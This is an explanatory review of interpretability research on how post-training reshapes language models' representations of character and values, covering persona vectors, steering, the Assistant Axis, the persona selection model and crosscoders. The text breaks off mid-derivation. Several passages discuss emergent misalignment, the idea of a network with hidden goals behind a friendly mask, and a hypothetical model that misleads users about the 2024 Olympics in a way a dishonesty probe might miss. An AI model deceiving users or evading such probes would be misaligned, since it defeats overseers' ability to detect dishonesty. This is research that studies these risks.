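# How post-training changes the way language models represent character and values

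## Base models, post-training and directions in activation space

Developers build an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two steps. They first train a large neural network to predict text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a document in many voices. They then train the same network further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to a recognizable character, such as one that is polite and reluctant to take sides in politics. This second step is called post-training, and it produces the post-trained model.

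Anyone who tries both models can see that they behave differently, but it is harder to establish how they differ internally. Researchers can record the numbers a network computes while it processes or generates text, and look for patterns that go with a character trait, a political leaning or a moral concept. By doing this before and after post-training, they can find out what happened to each pattern. Such work is generally called model diffing, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares it to the version control programmers use to review changes to their code.

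### The stages of post-training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, so that the token that came next in the text receives a higher probability. This objective does not favour answering a question over continuing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a post-trained model answers that it is Paris.

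Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The training data pair prompts with good answers and include no examples of answers to avoid. The model learns to predict the answers token by token, with the same loss function as in pretraining. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write responses and not user questions. SFT also teaches the chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

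Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies such examples. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lead of one point therefore stands for a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, subject to a restraint:

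maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model as it stood when this stage began. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the two models have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. Lambert derives the exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the starting model gives a warm answer with probability 0.2 and a curt one with probability 0.8, and that the warm answer scores 2 and the curt one 0. With β = 1, the warm answer rises to about 0.65; with β = 0.5, to about 0.93. An answer that had no probability at the start still has none at the end, so in theory RLHF reweights what the model could already write. This is suggestive for any claim that post-training creates nothing new, but it does not prove one. The formula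 concerns the probabilities of whole answers, and two networks can agree on those while computing them in quite different ways. Real training also stops short of the exact solution.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r and minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

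The first term inside the brackets grows when the chosen answer becomes more probable than it was at the start of training, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss depends only on the difference between them, so DPO can lower it by making a rude or sycophantic answer less probable as well as by making a better one more probable.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a short program checks the answer for 77 and returns 1 or 0. For code, the check is often a set of tests. The reward does not depend on tone or values, so any effect of RLVR on character must be indirect.

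*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes using SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order, for both the reasoning model and the instruct model. Other developers repeat stages, change their order, or train several specialist models and merge their skills into one, so a finding about one post-training recipe may not hold for another. Lambert explains that character training, the developers' term for work on a model's personality, applies the same methods to data chosen for traits and manner.

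### Activations and directions

A language model computes in layers, several dozen of them in a typical model. At each layer it produces, for every token, a list of d numbers, where d often runs to a few thousand. This list is the activation at that layer and token. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer adds its output to the list that it received:

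h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of the attention module) + (output of the feed-forward block)

The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms the information at the current position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running sum, known as the residual stream, as a channel shared by all parts of the network. Information flows only forward through the text, and the model's next token depends on the activation at the last position after the final layer.

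Post-training starts from the base model's weights and normally keeps the architecture, so both versions have the same number of layers and the same d, and each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. A researcher can therefore give both versions the same text and compare their activations at the same layer and token, for instance layer 16 and token 40. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on compressing stored models, subtracted corresponding weights and found only minor differences between Llama 3.1 8B and three fine-tuned variants, but much larger ones between Llama and separately pretrained Mistral models. Small changes to the weights can still add up over many layers, so activations at the same place may not have the same meaning in both versions.

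An activation is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. The working assumption behind most of the research on character is that a trait varies along such a line. If v is a direction of length one, the projection v · h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) gives the activation's score on the trait. Two directions a and b can be compared by their cosine similarity,

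cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In thousands of dimensions, two directions drawn at random are almost always close to 0, so even a moderate cosine indicates a real relation. Barez and colleagues regard the linear assumption as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others. A single direction may also be only one of several places where a network stores a trait.

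To find the direction of a trait, researchers often compute a persona vector, following a recipe that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. They write one set of instructions that calls for the trait and another that suppresses it, let the model respond under both, and average the activations over the response tokens at one layer. The persona vector is the difference of the two means:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

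Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction with a description of a character called Alex, and the user's question with a situation Alex is in. It also discards responses that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The adaptation is sensible, but it makes base and post-trained models harder to compare. When the base vector comes from a story about Alex and the post-trained vector from an instruction, part of any angle between the two vectors may come from the difference in prompts.

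Another way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from the activation, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activation, but later layers may not use it.

To test for use, researchers intervene. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model writes:

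h' = h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α weaken it. If the text changes accordingly, the direction causally influences the output, although the intervention may also disturb other things. The size of α means little by itself, because activations in one model can be several times as long as in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore scale v to a fixed fraction of the typical activation length in the model they steer. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* places steering between prompting, which is easy but unstable, and training, which alters the weights.

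Unlike persona vectors and probes, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require a researcher to name the trait in advance. It learns a large dictionary D of directions and approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them, h ≈ Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries in z. Each component of the dictionary is called a latent, and in the best case it matches one concept that a person can recognize from the texts that activate it. Crosscoders extend this method to two models at once.

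### Four changes in a toy example

In a hypothetical network with two numbers per activation, the trait of warmth lies along the direction (1, 0), so the first number is the warmth score. The base model can play four characters. The drill sergeant scores −2 on warmth, the tax inspector −1, the teacher 1 and the nurse 2. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.58. A later layer multiplies the score by a weight of 1 and adds the result to the odds of a warm reply.

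After post-training, the same four characters score 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean has shifted from 0 to 1, so even the drill sergeant is now on the warm side of the old midpoint. The standard deviation has also fallen to 0.16, a compression that makes the characters hard to tell apart. A shift alone would have given −1, 0, 2 and 3, and compression alone would have given −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

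The persona vector from the two cold characters to the two warm ones is (3, 0) in the base model and (0.3, 0) in the post-trained model. The cosine between the two vectors is 1, so the direction is the same, and a study that reported only cosines would miss both changes. A probe fitted to the base model, with its threshold at 0, would classify all four characters as warm in the post-trained model. A new probe with its threshold at 1 would sort them perfectly, but only without noise. If single responses scattered around each character's score with a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance between the cold and warm groups would drop from six times the scatter to 0.6 times, and the groups would overlap heavily. This distance relative to the scatter is the groups' separability along the direction.

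If the base scores stay the same but the direction rotates from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the nurse moves from (2, 0) to (1.2, 1.6). Both directions have length one, so their cosine is 0.6 and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Along the new direction, the nurse still scores 2 and the spread of the four characters is unchanged. Measuring along the old direction gives −1.2, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.2, which could be mistaken for compression. A researcher using a sparse dictionary might instead mistake the rotated direction for a new feature. Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a feature that training introduced from an old one that has rotated.

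In the last change, the direction and the scores return to their original values, but the later layer's weight on the warmth score becomes 0. The nurse still scores 2 and the drill sergeant −2, but their replies are now equally warm. Means, spreads, cosines and probes are the same as before post-training, so only steering reveals the change. Adding 1 to the warmth score used to raise the odds of a warm reply and now has no effect. In a real network, the weight may only shrink, or it may change sign, so that a higher score makes a warm reply less likely. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which studies judgments of authorship and truth, also distinguishes what a model represents from how it uses that representation to produce an answer.

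| State of the model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Cosine with base direction | Weight on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift and compression | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation (measured along the new direction) | 0 | 1.58 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Disconnection | 0 | 1.58 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers hold four views of what post-training does to character and values, and each emphasizes a different change. On the selection view, a base model has already learned many characters, and post-training brings out one of them. The main change is a shift, and one way to measure it is along the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many enacted roles to the default assistant. On the addition view, post-training builds representations that the base model lacked. The main change is the appearance of new directions, which rotation most resembles in the toy example. On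 the disconnection view, values from pretraining remain in the activations but lose their influence on the answers, as when the weight goes to zero. On the narrowing view, post-training reduces the range of characters that the model can enact, which is compression.

These views can each hold for different traits in the same model. For example, post-training could shift a model's warmth, disconnect its political leanings and add a direction for refusing dangerous requests. The views conflict only when their predictions differ for the same trait in the same model.

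## The view that post-training selects a character learned in pretraining

A base model predicts the next word of a novel, an interview or a forum thread better when it takes into account who is speaking, because a speech by Barack Obama continues differently from a complaint by an anonymous forum user. On the selection view, the assistant is also a character that the model learned to represent in order to predict text.

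Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They don't claim that the idea is original, and other writers had discussed it since at least 2022. They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then refines the model's picture of one persona, which they call the Assistant. In their account, people who use an AI product interact primarily with that persona.

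On this view, the Assistant is distinct from the network that computes its words, as a character is distinct from an author. Marks and colleagues doubt that beliefs or goals can be attributed to the network, but think it reasonable to attribute them to the character. If they are right, someone who knew the Assistant's traits could predict most of what the product does. This view would also explain some odd slips. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which is less surprising if the Assistant draws on human characters.

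Most proponents use "selection" to mean something looser than picking out a finished character. Marks and colleagues write of eliciting and refining a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an assistant that post-training assembles from fragments of many speakers' personas, with values that depend on what those fragments contain. Such an assistant could have a combination of traits that no single speaker had, even though each trait came from some speaker.

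### Training examples as evidence about a character

The strictest version of the view treats post-training as conditioning, in the sense of probability theory. The base model is uncertain about who is speaking, and each training example is a piece of evidence. For a character c and examples with prompts x and answers y,

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) · P(y₁ | x₁, c) · … · P(yₙ | xₙ, c)

Suppose the base model gives a careful expert a probability of 0.1 and a careless forum user 0.9. The expert would write a typical training answer with probability 0.5, and the forum user with probability 0.05. The expert's probability rises to 0.53 after one example, 0.92 after two and 0.99 after three, but neither character changes. The exact solution of RLHF has the same form, with e^(r/β) in place of the likelihood, so a high reward raises an answer's probability in the same way that strong evidence raises a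 character's.

This view would explain why narrow training can have broad effects. Training a model on an answer that only a certain kind of person would give makes it more likely to show that person's other traits. Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. The training data need not include the assistant's own answers. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters shifted the assistant's behaviour towards that of the characters who resembled the assistant.

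Marks and colleagues think strict conditioning is a somewhat stronger claim than the evidence supports. Still, it gives the clearest prediction about a network's internals, which is that post-training should keep the base model's directions for traits and shift only the scores along them.

### Representations that carry over

The broadest evidence for this prediction comes from sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on the post-trained model. Individual latents also seem to keep their meaning. Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm were strongly active on ordinary texts in which people show these traits. When they added the same latents to the activations during a conversation, the Assistant showed the traits too. Latents for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa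 and for computer-controlled video game characters were also often active in conversations, so the available characters aren't all human.

Studies of single behaviours point in the same direction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies attention heads, the subunits of the attention module, that lead a post-trained Llama model to agree with an opinion the user has stated. The researchers repeated the analysis on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that post-training had amplified the heads that carry a stated opinion, rather than installing the mechanism from scratch, and had left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. Post-training thus gave an inherited signal more influence on the output instead of disconnecting it.

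*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion probes work as well on base models as on post-trained ones, although post-training rearranges the geometry of the representations. A probe trained separately on each model would still work if post-training had rotated the representations, so equal accuracy shows that the information survived, but not that it is still encoded in the same direction.

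Marks and colleagues also warn that some representations in post-trained models are not inherited from pretraining, and that the inherited ones may be easier to find. A feature learned from human writing probably matches a concept people have a word for, whereas a feature that post-training created from scratch might resemble nothing familiar. Researchers who study the features they can interpret would then find mostly inherited ones and overestimate how common they are. Transferring dictionaries has a related weakness, because a dictionary trained on the base model contains only directions that were useful in that model, and anything new tends to end up in the reconstruction error.

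### A map of characters

If the Assistant is one character among many, researchers should be able to find its place among the others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for it in three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They listed 275 human and non-human roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role. They collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions to capture the models' default behaviour.

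A second language model then classified each response as playing its role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, Lu and colleagues grouped the full and partial role-play responses separately and discarded any group with fewer than ten. They then averaged each remaining group's middle-layer activations over all response tokens. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model, because one role could yield both a full and a partial vector.

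To see how the roles differ, they subtracted the mean of all role vectors and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Four components were enough to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama, which are small numbers for spaces with thousands of dimensions. But these components describe differences between averages. On 18,777 individual responses from ordinary chats, the components of this persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects what the responses were about and how they were worded.

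The first component was nearly the same in all three models. A role's loading on it measures how closely the role's vector aligns with the component, and these loadings correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. Lu and colleagues then projected the default assistant onto the top ten components and found that it was extreme only on the first. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from one end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the others.

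The Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of the fully played roles to the default assistant, points in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer in every model. This agreement is informative because the first component comes from the roles alone and might have described something else, such as age or mood. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because the partial role-play vectors come from responses in which the model still identified itself as an AI. Some of the variation along the first component may therefore come from whether the model had dropped that identity.

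Lu and colleagues used steering to confirm that the axis affects behaviour. They asked the models to act as debuggers, lawyers and other roles close to the Assistant, and then asked them who they were. Without steering, Qwen typically answered that it was a language model from Alibaba. When steered away from the Assistant, it invented a human name and years of professional experience. With stronger steering, the models tended to write mystical, theatrical prose. Long conversations about a user's emotional troubles, or about the model's own nature, moved the activations in the same direction without steering. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of persona space but only "loosely tethers" it there. This is what one would expect if the other characters were still available.

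### Testing the axis in base models

The selection view is a claim about where post-trained models get their characters. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) turns this claim into the research question of how much of a post-trained model's behaviour one can understand by examining the base model. Lu and colleagues ran two experiments that took this approach.

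For the first, they used Gemma 2 27B, the only one of their three models with a public base version. They recorded the base model's activations on the post-trained model's responses and repeated the rest of the procedure. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model, and the default assistant again lay at one end of the first component. The two models' vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.99. Lu and colleagues infer that these axes probably already exist in base models and come from the pretraining texts.

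The cosine of 0.99 is weaker evidence if the role vectors still contain the average activation that all roles share. For example, the vectors (20, 1) and (20, −1) have a cosine of 0.995, but subtracting their mean leaves vectors that point in opposite directions. The cosines of the components are better evidence because the analysis subtracts the mean first.

A larger problem is that the base model only read the responses, all of which the post-trained model had written. A pirate's monologue differs from a consultant's advice in vocabulary, subject and rhythm. Any network that models text well should represent such differences, and two networks with similar weights should represent them similarly. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that post-training built the distinction between assistant-like and other speakers from nothing, since the base model's activations vary most along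 almost the same direction. But it doesn't show that the base model would use this direction when writing as a character, or that a consultant in its own stories would fall where the Assistant does.

In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models then completed sentences that began with phrases such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". The researchers collected 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength, and a language model sorted them into categories.

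Steering the models towards the Assistant made their speakers more often describe supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind and helpful more often. Gemma's speakers became less extraverted and less neurotic, and Llama's became less open to experience. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant axis comes mainly from helpful and harmless human characters, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

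The origin of the steering direction limits this conclusion. Suppose the axis is (0.6, 0.8), where the first number represents a kind of helpfulness the base model already uses and the second represents something only the post-trained model's later layers can use. Adding this axis to the base model would make its speakers more helpful, but the second component would have no visible effect. The same shift towards therapists and consultants would appear even though the larger part of the axis was new. So the result shows that the axis overlaps with something in the base model, but not by how much. The sorting may also have favoured human types. The final categories for a speaker's purpose include coaching, medicine and religion but none for AI systems, so a completion about being a chatbot would probably have counted as "other".

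These experiments do not fully support the claim by Marks and colleagues that the same axis exists in the base counterparts of the models studied. The comparison of components covers only Gemma. The steering experiment adds Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, and steering the base model with it gave ambiguous results. A more convincing experiment would derive the axis from the base model's own writing and test it on the post-trained model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for individual traits and found that persona vectors from early in pretraining still steer the post-trained model.

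### An assistant steered into a frozen base model

Another approach is to leave a base model's weights unchanged and see how little it takes to make it behave like an assistant. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such an experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base. The experimenter trained one steering vector for each of the model's 36 layers, or three per layer in some runs. This added 92,000 or 276,000 trainable parameters to a model with about four billion. The training data was between 100 and 20,000 conversations from Tulu 3, a public dataset for supervised fine-tuning.

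With the vectors added, the base model answered questions, followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. It approached the scores of the post-trained Qwen3-4B in a small evaluation of 25 tasks, which Claude Haiku 4.5 graded. Its main problem was failing to end its turn, and it sometimes went on to write the user's next message. With one of the better sets of vectors, trained on 1,250 conversations and applied at 1.5 times its normal strength, the model typically sustained six to eight exchanges before this happened. Two of the eleven runs produced gibberish.

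A strength of the design is that each vector is the same for every token and every question, so it can't contain the capital of France or the steps of a calculation. The differences between answers must come from the frozen network. An intervention this simple probably couldn't work unless the base model could already compute most of what an assistant needs to say.

But the title overstates the result. The vectors were trained to minimize prediction loss on assistant conversations, which is supervised fine-tuning with very few parameters. They may have brought out a character that was already there, or taught the model some of the manner and format of an assistant. The evaluation covered helpfulness, coherence, instruction-following and the ending of turns, so it doesn't show whether the steered model had the same values as the post-trained model.

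Similar behaviour also doesn't imply a similar mechanism. The vectors had lengths of around 0.5 or less in most runs, while the activations of both the base and the post-trained model mostly had lengths between 400 and 1,000. The experimenter took this as a sign that ordinary post-training works quite differently.

Marks and colleagues point out that the pretraining data of later models includes information about earlier chatbots. A recent base model trained on many conversations with AI assistants may therefore have learned the Assistant itself in pretraining, whereas an older one would have had to build it from characters such as consultants and coaches.

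### The Assistant among other characters

If one network plays all the characters, they might share a mechanism for preferring one thing to another. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues tested this in two post-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B (*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, 2026). They repeatedly had a model choose which of two tasks to carry out. They used the choices to compute a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the task's description. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

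The crucial test applied this probe to other characters. In Gemma, the preferences of an "evil" persona created by a prompt correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have correlated with the evil persona's preferences at about the same level. Instead, they correlated at +0.243. When the evil persona was active, the probe also scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its scores for the Assistant. A separate text encoder given the same conversations showed no such reversal, so the wording alone does not seem to explain it. The comparison of the two Gemma 2 models would benefit from the same kind of control.

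Gilg and colleagues got a stronger result from steering. They added the probe's direction to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. Across six personas in Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%. On open-ended prompts, the same direction seemed to make the evil persona more evil. The direction appears to represent something like "what the current character considers good".

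How much the characters share is less certain. The abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* on the website of the machine learning conference ICML calls the representation "largely shared across personas". The revised paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the numbers better. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's preferences, compared with about 75% for the Assistant's. Steering along the direction had no comparable effect in Qwen. Most of the personas came from prompts, and the evidence is mixed for those produced by fine-tuning. The probe transferred between fine-tuned characters in Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly at all between Qwen's default assistant and a version fine-tuned into a sadist. The fine-tuned characters matter most here because post-training also changes weights. Gilg and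 colleagues studied only post-trained models, so the direction could have been learned in pretraining, or post-training could have created it and every prompted persona then used it.

Prompted personas may be the wrong comparison. When a user asks a chatbot to be a pirate, the pirate might be an independent character or the Assistant playing one. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare three situations in the post-trained Gemma-3-4B: the default assistant, assigned roles such as a janitor or a dog, and characters in stories that the model wrote on request. After strict filtering, the default assistant shared 44 latents with the assigned roles and seven with the stories at the middle layer examined.

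Steering with a few latents brought out assistant-like behaviour, for instance by making a role-played character admit to being an AI. At the middle and late layers, these latents were active for the default assistant and, more weakly, for assigned roles, but not for story characters. There were only five of them at the middle layer and two at the late one, too few for percentages to mean much. But the pattern fits poorly with a simple reading of the selection view, on which the Assistant should resemble a character in a story. It also suggests that the persona space mapped by Lu and colleagues may partly be a space of the Assistant's performances, since all 275 of their roles were parts that an assistant had been told to play.

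### How complete the account is

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant explains everything an AI product does, and they discuss a range of views. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant. This view is usually pictured as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, with a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals.

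Between these extremes they place the router, a simple mechanism that switches between characters. In their example, developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a lying version of Alice, a well-informed character. Or it might switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Then the product misleads the user even though no character is lying, and a probe for dishonesty might detect nothing.

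They give two reasons to expect that characters explain most of a language model's behaviour. Post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, and adapting an existing character is a simpler way to fit the training data than building a new source of goals. They concede that the evidence for the first reason is mixed. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in one study, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They also expect the first reason to weaken as developers put more computation into post-training, although they had not noticed the view becoming a less reliable guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

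One of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Assistant character affects only the Assistant's turns. A user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, such as a probability problem about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the harmless task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences influenced the model's predictions even though it was predicting the user's words.

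Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on three families of open models. He paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and varied both the order of the tasks and the side of the coin, which gave 400 items. The bias is the average probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores 0. Base models stayed near 0, except for a mild bias in the largest Qwen model. The post-trained Qwen 2.5 14B reached 0.66 (83% for the harmless outcome), but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.08 (54%). Within each family, the bias generally grew with model size.

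Post-training normally doesn't directly teach a model what users will write, but Nguyen found that the bias followed the Assistant's preferences. The more strongly a model preferred one of two harmless tasks when asked directly, the more it biased the coin toward that task, with a pooled correlation of 0.46 over 600 comparisons. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, whose developers published the intermediate versions, the bias was absent after SFT and appeared with DPO. It never appeared in a parallel reasoning model, whose DPO data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of the conduct of an assistant.

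A defender of the selection view can reply that the Assistant's traits leak into the other voices the network produces, an explanation Marks and colleagues also offer. They mention two other possibilities. The network may itself have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Nguyen's results do not show whether the cause is leakage or a change in the underlying predictor. He proposes training models into several distinct characters and checking whether the bias changes to match each one. Whatever the explanation, a model that only predicted text would have no basis for predicting that a fair coin will favour harmless tasks, which is one reason Marks and colleagues reject strict conditioning.

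Post-trained models also contain some representations their base models lack. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which features specific to the post-trained model made up less than 1% of the total. These often concern refusals, false information in a prompt, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers of the chat template. Marks and colleagues do not know whether these features extend the Assistant or amount to learning from scratch, and they ask whether the distinction is important. Even a small share of new features could have a large effect, because a single one for refusing requests could change more answers than thousands of inherited features.

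## The view that post-training adds features: what crosscoders find

If post-training builds representations that the base model lacked, researchers should be able to list them. Comparing two separately trained sparse autoencoders is a poor way to do this, because each may divide the activations into concepts differently, so a latent that appears in only one dictionary may not be a new feature. A crosscoder avoids having to match latents by learning one dictionary for both models. Much of the evidence that post-training adds features comes from crosscoders, but early versions greatly overstated the number of new features.

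### One dictionary with two sets of directions

A crosscoder reads the activations of both models at the same layer and token, and computes one number for each latent j:

f_j = max(0, e_j^base · h_base + e_j^post · h_post + c_j)

The vectors e_j and the constant c_j are learned, and f_j is zero for most latents on any given token. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activation from the same numbers f_j, but with separate directions d_j:

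ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j · d_j^base + b^base

ĥ_post = Σ_j f_j · d_j^post + b^post

A latent therefore corresponds to whatever makes it fire, and its two directions show how each model encodes this. If the direction for warmth rotates from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier toy example, one latent can still represent warmth in both models. The cosine between its two directions is then 0.6.

In the original version, training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

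|h_base − ĥ_base|² + |h_post − ĥ_post|² + μ · Σ_j f_j · (|d_j^base| + |d_j^post|)

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions, which favours latents that belong to only one model. If the directions have lengths 1 and 0.1, removing the shorter one lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined together, it would fall only from 1.005 to 1, and the incentive to remove the shorter direction would be weak.

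Researchers then sort the latents by their relative norm difference:

Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (|d_j^post| − |d_j^base|) / max(|d_j^post|, |d_j^base|))

A latent scores 0 if it has no post-trained direction, 0.5 if its two directions are equally long, and 1 if it has no base direction. Researchers commonly call latents base-only if they score 0.1 or less, shared if they score between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if they score 0.9 or more. A chat-only latent may therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its post-trained one.

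### Early results from Claude

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in October 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the others were shared. Almost all shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the alignment was very low or negative, and the researchers suspected that the post-trained model used the same concepts in a new way.

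Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, so counting them may not directly measure how much post-training had added. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reported that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated texts.

They reproduced the high firing rates with synthetic data and traced them to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models, but an exclusive latent reduces it in only one. When the dictionary is too small for all the concepts, an exclusive latent has to fire on many inputs to reduce the error as much as a shared one would. The effect appeared with 700 true concepts and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents. Real models probably contain far more concepts than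 any current dictionary can hold.

The remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for features that both models share, and to apply only a tenth to a fifth of the usual sparsity penalty to these latents. Most of the latents exclusive to one model then became interpretable. In a comparison of a base model with an assistant, the exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

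The two models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. If post-training mainly added concepts, the post-trained model should have had more. The synthetic data produced equal numbers when both models had the same concepts but activated them at different times, because the crosscoder learned a separate latent for each model.

### Two ways to mistake an old concept for a new one

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed examination of the method. It studies Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with public base and post-trained versions. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer, using web text and chat conversations. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 latents appeared to be chat-only, but the researchers then identified two flaws that could make a latent look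 chat-only when the base model also has the concept.

They call one of these flaws complete shrinkage. Suppose that a latent fires at 1 on one token and at 2 on another. Its direction accounts for 1 and 2 units of the post-trained model's activations, and for 0.4 and 0.8 units of the base model's. The concept is present in both models, but at 40% strength in the base model. If the latent's base direction has length s, the squared errors on the two tokens add up to

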